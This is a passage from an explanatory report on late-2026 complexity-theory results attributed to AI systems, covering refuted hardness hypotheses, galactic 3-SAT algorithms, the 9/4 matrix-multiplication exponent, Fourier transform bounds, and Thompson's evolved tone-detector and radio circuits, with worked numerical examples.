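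- Algebrization. Some proofs get around the 1975 barrier by replacing logical formulas with polynomials. In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson extended the oracle argument to cover these too.

Maier adds that, for general circuits, the best known lower bound for any specific function is only a little above three gates per input. Using circuits to prove that P and NP differ would require a lower bound that grows faster than every polynomial.

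The question was still open on 28 November 2026, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported speculation that AI companies were holding back some of their discoveries. In one public attempt, Brilliant, a company that makes design software, has set AI agents to work on the problem and accepts only claims that Lean has checked. After about twenty hours, 117 agents had proved 457 small lemmas and refuted five claims, but none of the project's six approaches had a checked result that counted as a milestone. Maier points out that the number of lemmas doesn't measure progress towards an answer.

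Settling whether P equals NP would not directly determine what computers can do in practice. If P equals NP, the fastest algorithm for the travelling salesman problem might still take n¹⁰⁰ steps for n cities. If P does not equal NP, AI could still find shortcuts for the particular problems that encryption relies on, as Basu and Sabin note.

### Permanents and determinants

In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant proposed an algebraic version of the question, known as VP versus VNP. It concerns two quantities computed from a square matrix, the determinant and the permanent. Both add up products that take one entry from each row and each column. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc and the determinant is ad − bc. A matrix with 20 rows has more than 10¹⁸ such products.

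Subtracting a multiple of one row from another doesn't change a matrix's determinant. A computer can therefore use such subtractions to turn every entry below the diagonal into zero, then multiply the diagonal entries to get the determinant. This takes about n³ operations for an n × n matrix. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) has determinant 4 − 6 = −2. Subtracting three times the first row from the second gives the rows (1, 2) and (0, −2), and the determinant is still 1 × (−2) = −2. But the same subtraction changes the permanent from 10 to −2, so this method doesn't work for the permanent.

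Permanents are useful for counting. If a matrix has a 1 where a worker can do a job and a 0 where they can't, its permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job.

Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no circuits of polynomial size built from additions, multiplications and constants. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof, and OpenAI released another later that day. Aaronson gives their lower bounds:

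| Proof | Operations needed, at least |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | e^(c(log n)^(4/3)) |
| OpenAI | e^(c(log n)^(5/4)) |

The constant c is positive and may differ between the two proofs. If c is 1 and the logarithms are natural, Anthropic's bound is n to the power (log n)^(1/3). This power grows without limit, so the bound eventually exceeds every polynomial, but the growth is very slow. The power is about 2.4 when n is a million and doesn't reach 10 until n is about 10⁴³⁴. When n is a million, OpenAI's bound is about n^1.9, which is less than the n² steps needed to read the matrix. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations, so the true answer could be far higher than either bound. Still, the two bounds were a huge advance. A few months earlier, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, Aaronson had been most excited by an AI-found lower bound of n² log log n.

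On Aaronson's first reading, both proofs compress circuits in a complicated way and finish with a diagonal argument, which is presumably how they avoid the natural-proofs barrier. They also show that rewriting a permanent as a determinant requires a matrix of more than polynomial size. Ketan Mulmuley had founded a research programme, Geometric Complexity Theory, to prove this, but neither proof uses that theory.

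The theorem covers only circuits that add and multiply. An ordinary program can do other things, such as read the individual digits of a matrix entry, so the theorem doesn't prove that permanents are hard for ordinary computers.

### Approximation and randomness

When an exact solution takes too long to find, an approximate one may be good enough. The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns the limits of approximation. Each equation in a unique game fixes the difference between two unknowns, counting round a clock with p hours. With p = 5, for example, the equations might be

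x₂ − x₁ = 2, x₃ − x₂ = 4, x₃ − x₁ = 1.

If every equation can hold at once, the problem is easy. Setting x₁ = 0 gives x₂ = 2 and then x₃ = 6, which is 1 on a five-hour clock, and the last equation also holds. But if a few equations are wrong, an error in one unknown spreads to the others. OpenAI's October proof shows that, for large enough p, finding values that satisfy even 1% of the equations is NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete problems) when 99% of them could hold together. Dana Moshkovitz explains this result in an abstract that Aaronson (2026) posted in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*.

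Many other limits follow from this one. In *Approximately Hard* (Simons Foundation, 2011), Wigderson called the conjecture "an anchor" for an enormous number of approximation problems. One of them is to divide a network's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A method from the 1990s guarantees about 87.8% of the best possible number. If the conjecture is true, no polynomial-time method can guarantee more unless P equals NP.

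*Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) explains that Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra had already proved a weaker version of the conjecture, in which only about half of the equations can hold at the same time.

Before October, the hardness of these problems depended on two unproved assumptions, the Unique Games Conjecture and P ≠ NP. It now depends only on P ≠ NP, so the theorem doesn't prove that any of them is hard.

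OpenAI's October release also included a proof that L = BPL. L is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with very little memory, an amount that grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. BPL is the same class for computers that can also flip coins and make occasional errors. For example, a computer can check whether a maze has a route to the exit by wandering at random, remembering only its position and how many steps it has taken. In a maze with a million junctions, the position takes only 20 bits. If there is a route and the computer wanders long enough, it will almost certainly reach the exit. In 2005 Omer Reingold found a way to solve this problem without randomness, still using very little memory, and the new theorem implies that the same is possible for every problem in BPL. Theorists also expect that P = BPP, the equivalent statement for polynomial time,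 but Aaronson noted that the release didn't settle that.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is a standard NP-complete problem. The input is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not-x₂ or x₃", each with at most three variables, and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to the variables satisfies every clause. With n variables there are 2ⁿ assignments to try, but the fastest known methods take about 1.31ⁿ steps, or 2^(0.39n).

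In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a limit to this kind of progress. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is the assumption that, for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in order 2^(εn) steps. If ETH is true, someone might still replace 0.39 with a smaller number, but not with an arbitrarily small one. ETH is a much stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, and theorists have used it to derive hundreds of lower bounds for other problems.

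On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm that refutes ETH. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), published the next day, describes another, which an internal Claude model found and which Anthropic has formalised in Lean. Both algorithms count the choices that satisfy every clause, which is at least as hard as deciding whether there are any. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, both take

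2^O(n log log n / √log n) steps.

As n grows, √log n outgrows log log n, so the exponent eventually becomes smaller than any fixed fraction of n.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's methods with a small example. It uses two clauses, "x₁ or x₂" and "x₂ or x₃", where each variable is 1 (true) or 0 (false). A clause scores 1 if a choice of values satisfies it and 0 if not. Multiplying the two scores for each of the eight possible choices and adding the results gives 5, the number of choices that satisfy both clauses. Counting would be quicker if the clauses shared no variables, but both contain x₂.

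The method replaces x₂ in the second clause with (1 − T)x₂ + Tx₃, where T is an adjustable number. The total becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause contains only x₃, so the two clauses share no variables. Three choices of x₁ and x₂ satisfy the first clause and one choice of x₃ satisfies the second, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3. From this value and the line's slope of −2, the computer can calculate the total at T = 0, which is 5.

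With many variables, the line becomes a complicated curve and the clauses never separate completely. The hard part of the method is limiting the effects of both problems.

### How large an input would have to be

The O in the running time hides a constant that multiplies the exponent. If that constant is 1 and a formula has a million variables, the calculation is as follows. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 19.93, the logarithm of that is about 4.32, and the square root of 19.93 is about 4.46. The exponent is therefore about 4.32/4.46, or 97%, of n, only 3% less than the exponent for trying every choice. OpenAI's paper uses natural logarithms, which make the reduction 29%.

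| Variables | Exponent as a share of n, base-2 logarithms | Natural logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 105% | 74% |
| 1 million | 97% | 71% |
| 1 trillion | 84% | 63% |
| 10⁸⁰ | 49% | 38% |

The older algorithms had an exponent of 39% of n. Even with a constant of 1, the new formula beats them only above about 10⁷⁹ variables if the logarithms are natural, or 10¹⁶⁸ if they are base 2. For comparison, the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

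The real constants are much worse. Dias and Lima calculate that with a constant of 3 and natural logarithms, OpenAI's formula would beat trying every choice only above about 10¹²⁶ variables. Other researchers have calculated sizes from the algorithms themselves. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, found the sizes below which OpenAI's two methods just try every choice. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimated the size above which Anthropic's algorithm would beat the best earlier ones, then improved the algorithm.

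| Algorithm | Smallest input on which it could help |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, main method | 2^(10¹⁰) variables |
| OpenAI, method in the appendix | 2^131,071 variables and clauses |
| Anthropic, any 3-SAT formula | 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables, or 2^(8.6 × 10⁹) after Majdoddin's changes |
| Anthropic, as many clauses as variables | 2^33,858 clauses, or about 2⁴²⁰ after Majdoddin's changes |

These are galactic algorithms, which would help only on inputs with more variables than the observable universe has atoms (about 10⁸⁰, or 2²⁶⁶). Better engineering is unlikely to fix this, so a practical algorithm would need a different idea. Majdoddin proved, using a simplified measure of computation, that no algorithm in a broad family that includes Anthropic's can help with general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

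### The older hypothesis that survives

In 1990 Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed a weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. It applies to formulas with clauses of any length and rules out running times of 2^(L^(1−ε)) for every ε > 0, where L is the length of the formula. An algorithm that ran in time 2^(L^0.99) would refute it. The new algorithms don't, because they reduce the exponent by a factor smaller than any fixed positive power of L.

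Brunner and colleagues show that many of the lower bounds based on ETH still hold with slightly smaller exponents. Theorists usually derive such bounds by translating 3-SAT into another problem, so that a fast algorithm for the other problem would also solve 3-SAT quickly. One translation turns 3-SAT into colouring a network's nodes with three colours so that no two linked nodes match. Under ETH, the exponent had to grow at least in proportion to the number of nodes, n. Under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, it can be smaller, but not as small as n^0.99. If a translation squares the size of the input, the lower bound on the exponent drops from about √n to slightly less. Brunner and colleagues contrast this with a WIRED headline that called decades of research "irrelevant".

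The older hypothesis can't distinguish exponents such as n and n log n, so it doesn't recover every lower bound exactly. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, recovers some of the sharper bounds from another unproved assumption, about how hard it is to find k nodes in a network that are all linked to one another.

The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger form of ETH, has also been disproved. It was the assumption that the best possible running time approaches 2ⁿ as clauses are allowed to get longer. Brunner and colleagues note that a version with no limit on clause length is still open.

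### Faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths

Hardness hypotheses also cover problems that computers can solve in polynomial time. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero, as −8, 1 and 7 do. The textbook method sorts the list and then, for each number, sweeps through the rest for two that cancel it, which takes order n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of n points on a map, which takes order n³ steps by the textbook method. After decades of work, people had improved these times only by factors smaller than any fixed positive power of n, and many theorists assumed that nobody could do better.

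Claude found algorithms that solve 3SUM in fewer than order n² steps and all-pairs shortest paths in fewer than order n³. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents versions that take order n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps. If the hidden constant factors were the same as in the textbook methods, the 3SUM algorithm would save about 1% of the time on a list of a million numbers, and the list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers for the algorithm to halve the time.

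Both algorithms come from the same new method for multiplying matrices when only some entries of the answer matter. Claude took a 1982 algorithm by Don Coppersmith and left out the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other matrix methods, without success.

Theorists had already shown how to translate 3SUM and shortest paths into this matrix problem. They did so to argue that the matrix problem was hard, since a fast method for it would also speed up the other two. Once there was a fast method, the same translations gave faster algorithms for both, and for many related problems, such as one biologists use to compare RNA structures.

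Lower bounds for restricted kinds of algorithm still hold. For example, a program that only adds path lengths and picks the smaller of two lengths needs on the order of n³ steps to find all the shortest paths. The new algorithm doesn't contradict this theorem, because it also converts the lengths into a different problem and multiplies integers.

*3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, November 2026) explains a faster 3SUM algorithm in about five pages. The algorithm uses little more than repeated subtraction and hashing (mapping large numbers to smaller ones). The same approach also refutes a wider hypothesis about finding k numbers that add up to zero, for every odd k.

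### Beliefs that AI results tested in 2026

The table also includes results about multiplication and related problems. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reported OpenAI's proofs of the exact growth rates for matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform. Most of the beliefs that failed were claims that nobody could do much better than the best known algorithm. For matrix multiplication, however, many theorists had expected to find a faster method than the one that turned out to be optimal. The beliefs that held were mostly broader claims about how classes of problems are related.

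This may not be a reliable guide to the remaining hypotheses, because AI companies mostly announce the problems their systems solve. OpenAI's system solved only about a tenth of the roughly 4,000 problems the company gave it before the October release. Three days after that release, Aaronson wrote that he knew of no direct practical effects from any of its results.

| Belief | Did it hold? | Practical effect so far |
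|---|---|---|
| Permanents need circuits of more than polynomial size (VP ≠ VNP) | Yes | None known |
| Unique games are NP-hard to approximate | Yes | None known |
| Randomness adds no power when memory is very small (L = BPL) | Yes | None known |
| Quantum computers have no exponential advantage on yes-or-no questions about random bits | Yes | None known |
| 3-SAT takes 2^(εn) steps for some ε > 0 (ETH) | No | None, because the algorithms are galactic |
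| 3SUM takes about n² steps | No, n^1.9992 is enough | None known |
| All-pairs shortest paths takes about n³ steps | No, n^2.9995 is enough | None known |
| Multiplying n-digit numbers takes order n log n steps | No, very slightly fewer are enough | None known |
| The Fourier transform takes order n log n steps | No, about n√log n in the standard model | None known |
| Multiplying n × n matrices takes about n² steps | No, about n^2.25 | None known |
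| Structured-lattice problems are hard for quantum computers | No, for some of them as n grows | None on current encryption standards |

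## Algorithms that AI has found and humans had not

AI systems have found new algorithms that multiply matrices, analyse signals and plan networks in fewer steps, although computers had already been doing all three for decades. Of these tasks, people have been improving matrix multiplication the longest, since 1969.

### Strassen's seven multiplications

A matrix is a grid of numbers. To multiply two 2 × 2 matrices, with rows (a, b), (c, d) and (e, f), (g, h), the textbook method combines each row of the first with each column of the second. The answer has rows

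(ae + bg, af + bh) and (ce + dg, cf + dh).

The standard method takes eight multiplications to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices, and n³ to multiply two n × n matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do the 2 × 2 case with seven. The table uses one matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and another with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).

| Product | Value |
|---|---|
| m₁ = (a + d)(e + h) | 5 × 13 = 65 |
| m₂ = (c + d)e | 7 × 5 = 35 |
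| m₃ = a(f − h) | 1 × (−2) = −2 |
| m₄ = d(g − e) | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| m₅ = (a + b)h | 3 × 8 = 24 |
| m₆ = (c − a)(e + f) | 2 × 11 = 22 |
| m₇ = (b − d)(g + h) | (−2) × 15 = −30 |

Additions and subtractions then give the four entries of the answer:

- m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇ = 19
- m₃ + m₅ = 22
- m₂ + m₄ = 43
- m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆ = 50

The letters can also stand for blocks of a larger matrix, because the formulas never swap the order of two factors, which would usually change the product of two matrices. Doubling the size of the matrices therefore multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, much as Karatsuba's method replaces four products with three. The work for n × n matrices grows as n^2.807. For matrices with 1,024 rows, splitting into blocks ten times in a row takes about 282 million multiplications instead of 1.07 billion. *Using GPT-5 to prove new theorems on matrix multiplication* notes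 that mathematicians soon proved seven to be the minimum for the 2 × 2 case.

Theorists call the smallest achievable power of n the exponent of matrix multiplication. It can't be less than 2, because just writing down the answer takes n² steps (Quanta Magazine, *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal*, 2021).

### AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve

Strassen's method is a short list of formulas, so a computer can search for similar lists and check each one exactly. Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) treated this search as a single-player game. The board is a three-dimensional grid of numbers that records which products the answer needs. Each move subtracts a pattern corresponding to one multiplication, and the goal is to reduce every number to zero in as few moves as possible. A neural network learned to choose good moves by playing many games. For 4 × 4 matrices, applying Strassen's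 method twice takes 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor found a way to use 47, but only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

AlphaEvolve (2025), also from Google DeepMind, searches through programs. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become starting points for more changes. It found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. It also found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications in Google's own software, which made that operation 23% faster and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%.

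Searches like these need a problem where a program can score every attempt, and they work best on small cases. Applying the 48-multiplication method recursively to larger matrices gives an exponent of about 2.79, but theorists had already lowered the exponent to 2.38 by 1990.

### Matrix multiplication through polynomials

By 2026 theorists had lowered the exponent to 2.371177 by combining increasingly complicated formulas. OpenAI's system then reached 2.258 in September and 9/4, or 2.25, in October, by starting from polynomial multiplication instead.

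OpenAI proved that such algorithms exist without writing one down. Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, supplied one on 27 October, and three days later Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gave another, with a self-contained proof. Pass starts with a trick that does four polynomial multiplications for the price of three. Suppose we want to multiply A = 1 + 2z by each of

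P₁ = 3 + z, P₂ = 1 + z, P₃ = 2 + z, P₄ = 1 + 4z.

1. Multiply A by P₁ − zP₂, by P₂ − zP₃ and by P₃ − zP₄. The results are 3 + 6z − z² − 2z³, 1 + z − 3z² − 2z³ and 2 + 4z − 4z² − 8z³.
2. Add the first result, z times the second and z² times the third. Everything containing P₂ or P₃ cancels, which leaves AP₁ − z³AP₄ = 3 + 7z + 2z² − z³ − 6z⁴ − 8z⁵.
3. AP₁ has no power of z above z², and z³AP₄ has none below z³. We can therefore read off AP₁ = 3 + 7z + 2z² and AP₄ = 1 + 6z + 8z².
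4. Subtract the first result from AP₁ to get zAP₂, so AP₂ = 1 + 3z + 2z². AP₃ follows in the same way.

So far this saves nothing overall, because the three polynomials we multiplied by A have three coefficients each, nine in all, while the original four had eight in all.

OpenAI's system found a way to get six complete products and part of a seventh from the same five multiplications. With six polynomials and five differences, the sum in step 2 is AP₁ − z⁵AP₆, which has no z³ or z⁴ term. Adding a suitable extra term to each difference fills this gap with the two middle coefficients of a seventh product, AQ. The extra terms carry a symbol, ε, that keeps them separate from the rest, and a standard technique removes ε at the end. The differences still have only three coefficients each.

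To apply this to matrices, Pass uses polynomials whose coefficients are themselves matrices. An ordinary matrix product is then a product of two polynomials with one coefficient each. Applying the trick repeatedly, in many variables at once, turns it into products of longer polynomials whose coefficients are smaller matrices. This saves work because long polynomials can be multiplied efficiently. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, another short proof from 2026, relies on the fact that multiplying two polynomials with p coefficients each takes only 2p − 1 multiplications, not p².

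Pass ends up with a list of formulas like Strassen's, but for a much larger grid of blocks. If each use of the trick takes c multiplications, the method can reach any exponent above

3/2 × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

| c | Exponent |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.495 |
| 10 | 2.367 |
| 100 | 2.261 |
| 1,000 | 2.251 |

Even c = 10 beats the previous human record. As c grows, the ratio of the two logarithms approaches 3/2, and 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic" because its hidden constants are enormous. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that works in every field (a number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division).

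### Why no algorithm can beat 9/4

On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Aaronson recalled that colleagues had often been extremely confident that it was 2, though he had never seen a strong argument for that. He was more surprised that anyone could prove a lower bound above 2, which he had not expected to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. Earlier lower bounds were only constant multiples of n², such as Markus Bläser's 2.5n².

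Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, outlines the argument:

1. Suppose that some algorithm beats n^(9/4) by a fixed margin in the exponent.
2. That algorithm would make it possible to shrink certain networks of simple parts, each handling at most three bits, that test whether all the words in a list are different.
3. Shrinking the networks repeatedly would eventually make them smaller than another theorem allows.
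4. So the supposed algorithm doesn't exist.

The number 9/4 comes from a geometric picture. Matrix multiplication involves three matrices, two inputs and an answer, and each pair shares one index, such as the row number. The proof places the three matrices at points in a space and gives each shared index a weight based on the distance between its two matrices. In the critical arrangement, the points are the tips of a tripod with arms of length 1. Any two tips are 2 apart along the arms, so the weights of the three shared indices add up to 6. According to *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (Zhou, 2026), a bit shared by all three points has a weight of 8/3, and 6 divided by 8/3 is 9/4.

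OpenAI's paper also shows that multiplying two n × n matrices of any size takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, however many additions are used. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, that is about 3 million, roughly a hundredth of what Strassen's method uses, so the theorem does not rule out much better methods at practical sizes.

### Element distinctness

The theorem about list-checking networks turned out to be important in its own right. The element distinctness problem is to check whether every item in a list is different. Sorting the list solves it easily, but theorists also want to know how few logic gates a circuit for it could have. In 2026 two outside readers, Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT, noticed that OpenAI's theorem also gives an answer for ordinary circuits. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that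 OpenAI had not drawn attention to this. Zhou instead credits the circuit bound to Weis.

The auditing site Go Check Yourself (2026), in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, rebuilt OpenAI's Lean proof and added the missing link. Its own Lean proof turns any circuit with n input bits and s two-input gates into a network with at most n + 3s + 2 nodes. Small circuits would therefore give small networks, which OpenAI's theorem rules out. It follows that circuits for element distinctness need at least on the order of

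n(log n)^η

gates, for some fixed η greater than 0.

This bound eventually exceeds any fixed number of gates per input bit, whereas the best earlier bound for any specific function was only a little above three. But nobody has worked out a value for η from the proof, and it could be tiny. If η were 0.01, (log n)^η would not reach 3 until log n was about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Element distinctness is in P, so no lower bound for it could prove that P ≠ NP.

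Zamir concluded that people still have to decide which results matter, because the model had proved an important intermediate result without identifying it as important.

### The Fourier transform and integer multiplication

The Fourier transform breaks a list of samples, such as a sound recording, into frequencies. A close relative, the Walsh-Hadamard transform, shows how the fast method works using only addition and subtraction. For the numbers 5, 3, 2 and 1, it produces

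- 5 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 11
- 5 − 3 + 2 − 1 = 3
- 5 + 3 − 2 − 1 = 5
- 5 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 1

Computing each line separately takes 12 operations. The fast method first finds 5 + 3 = 8, 5 − 3 = 2, 2 + 1 = 3 and 2 − 1 = 1. It then combines those results to get 8 + 3 = 11, 2 + 1 = 3, 8 − 3 = 5 and 2 − 1 = 1. The two rounds take eight operations because the method uses each intermediate result twice. For a list of n numbers, it needs about log n rounds of n operations each, or about n log n in all. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, has the same growth rate.

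The algorithm OpenAI released in October barely beat n log n, replacing log n with log n to the power of about 0.9999999999999. If the hidden constants were equal, this would save roughly three operations in every ten trillion on a list of a million samples. Seven weeks later, OpenAI released an algorithm that takes about n√log n operations, along with a proof that no algorithm can use fewer.

Both results concern linear circuits, in which each gate multiplies two earlier values by constants and adds them. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, describes how the new algorithm saves work. The algorithm treats the Walsh-Hadamard transform as a series of operations that each multiply by 1 or −1, and processes many lists together. In almost every position, the exact result is given by a polynomial whose degree grows only as the square root of the number of operations. The positions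 where the polynomial fails are known in advance, and the algorithm corrects them separately.

The lower bound may be the greater achievement. In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern proved that the transform needs order n log n gates, but only for circuits whose constants are no larger than 1. Without such restrictions, nobody had proved that any specific transform of this general type needs more than order n gates.

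The practical gain is small. Maier calculates that for a million samples the new algorithm could be at most four or five times faster, even if its constant factors were no larger, because log n is about 20 and √log n is about 4.5. Real programs also spend much of their time moving data, which the linear-circuit model doesn't count.

OpenAI's integer multiplication algorithm, also from October, depends on faster transforms too. The November theorem settles the growth rate for multiplying polynomials but not integers, because each operation in a linear circuit counts as one gate however many digits the numbers have, whereas the running time of an integer multiplication algorithm includes the work on every digit.

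### Minimum spanning trees

Suppose an engineer wants to connect four towns as cheaply as possible, and the possible cables have these costs:

| Cable | Cost |
|---|---|
| A to B | 1 |
| B to C | 2 |
| A to C | 3 |
| C to D | 4 |
| B to D | 5 |

A simple method is to go through the cables from cheapest to most expensive and skip any that joins towns already connected. The method chooses A–B and B–C, skips A–C, chooses C–D and skips B–D, for a total cost of 7. The chosen cables form a minimum spanning tree. Sorting n cables by cost takes on the order of n log n steps, and theorists spent decades looking for a method whose running time grows only in proportion to n.

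Humans had already come extremely close to a linear-time algorithm that uses no randomness. Their best method without randomness took order n α(n) steps, where α(n) grows so slowly that it is at most 4 for any network that could exist. They also had a linear-time method that used random choices. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a linear-time algorithm that doesn't use random choices. Aaronson quotes their statement that GPT-6.2 Astra generated all the main ideas, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". The researchers checked the algorithm and then simplified it.

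### OpenAI's October release

The 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October, including the transform and multiplication algorithms, came from attempts on about 4,000 open problems. According to Aaronson, whole research communities had spent years on these problems, and the model used an average of about three hours of computing on each one it solved. The model was OpenAI's latest general model, which the company was considering releasing to customers. By contrast, OpenAI had used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

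The release did not settle whether P equals NP, though Aaronson assumed that OpenAI had tried. Lean had checked only some of the results. OpenAI later withdrew three unchecked manuscripts in algebraic geometry because of a sign error.

AI solved about a tenth of the problems on one attempt, but it may be able to solve others. OpenAI's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm appeared within three weeks, and by the end of November the company had also replaced its own transform, which was only a slight improvement, with an optimal one.

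### Unfamiliar steps on ordinary machines

These algorithms compute functions that people were already computing, and a laptop with enough memory and time could run any of them. Only the steps are new, and these often come from familiar mathematics. Pass's version of the matrix algorithm relies on cancelling terms in a sum, which students learn at school. The new idea was that a gap in that sum could hold part of another product.

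For three of the problems, later systems can't improve the growth rate by any meaningful amount.

| Problem | Best method before AI | AI-found method | Why it can't grow more slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | n^2.371 | n^2.25 | OpenAI's lower bound |
| Fourier transform | n log n | about n√log n | OpenAI's lower bound for linear circuits |
| Minimum spanning tree, without randomness | n α(n) | n | The algorithm must read every link |

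More intelligence could still produce algorithms with smaller hidden constants, or methods that work better on inputs of ordinary size. AlphaEvolve made this kind of improvement to Google's software. It saved computing time in practice without changing the exponent of matrix multiplication, whereas the algorithm with exponent 9/4 has not yet saved any.

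## Unfamiliar hardware and the physical limits on any computer

Automated searches can design new hardware as well as new algorithms, and since the 1990s they have produced working circuits that engineers can't fully explain.

### Thompson's tone detector

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, had a program design a circuit by trial and error on a real chip. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the experiment. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells that software can rewire. He used a 10 × 10 corner of the grid. A string of 1,800 bits determined what each cell did and how it connected to its neighbours.

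The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the waves with a clock, or with a resistor and a capacitor, but Thompson provided neither. Each cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, and one cycle of even the faster tone lasts at least 20,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible. The search worked like this:

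1. Start with 50 random strings.
2. Load each string onto the chip and play ten half-second bursts, five of each tone, in random order. The score is the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones.
3. Keep the best string. Make 49 new ones by combining parts of high-scoring strings and flipping two or three bits in each.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 5,000 generations.

The search took two to three weeks. None of the first 50 circuits could do the task, and the best gave 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations the best circuit mostly copied its input. By about generation 4,100 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

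Thompson could hold the outputs of 68 of the 100 cells constant without changing the circuit's behaviour, so only the other 32 mattered. A few of those 32 had no wired path to the output, yet holding the output of one of these cells constant badly disrupted the circuit. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

The chip's makers intended each cell to act as a switch that is either on or off, but the winning circuit depended on in-between voltages and tiny delays, which digital designers try to eliminate. In later tests, the circuit seemed completely inactive while its input was high, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input falling, its output correctly reflected how long the input had been high. Neither a simulation of the circuit nor a copy built from separate chips worked. Bird and Layzell suggest in *The Evolved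 Radio and its Implications* that the timing may have come from stray capacitance, meaning small amounts of charge that collect where no designer put a capacitor.

Thompson's circuit was also fragile.

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| About 31 °C, as during the search | Perfect |
| 43 °C, with a 60-watt bulb near the chip | The 10 kHz output sometimes dropped to 0 volts |
| 23.5 °C, with the laboratory windows open | The 1 kHz output sometimes jumped to 5 volts |
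| Another region of the same chip | The score fell by about 7%, but 100 more generations restored perfect performance |
| Another chip of the same model | Worse performance |

A short program can tell two tones apart by measuring the time between pulses, so Thompson's circuit does not compute a new function. But the experiment complicates the argument that a Turing machine can simulate whatever an AI system runs on a digital chip, because that argument assumes the chip behaves digitally. For a circuit like Thompson's, the argument has to rely on the modest physical thesis that no physical device computes a function Turing machines can't.

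### The evolved radio

Jon Bird and Paul Layzell describe a similar search that Layzell ran on a board of ten transistors and many programmable switches. The goal was a 25 kHz oscillator (a circuit that produces a regular wave) with no capacitors. Ten of the 20 runs succeeded. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%.

Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They had become radio receivers that amplified signals from nearby computers, using the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The signals stayed steady for the two milliseconds that each measurement lasted, so the circuits earned a good score. Another circuit stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

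Bird and Layzell argue that a search in simulation could not have found the radio, because a simulation contains only the effects its programmers include. Nobody would have thought to simulate the computers in the room. A search on real hardware can therefore find uses for physics its designers overlooked, but the results may depend on chance features of the laboratory.

### Radio chips that look like QR codes

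More recently, researchers have used such searches to design parts of the chips that send and receive radio signals. An engineer usually starts with a known layout and adjusts it. In inverse design, a program starts with the required performance and searches for a layout that achieves it, often by filling in a grid of tiny metal pixels.

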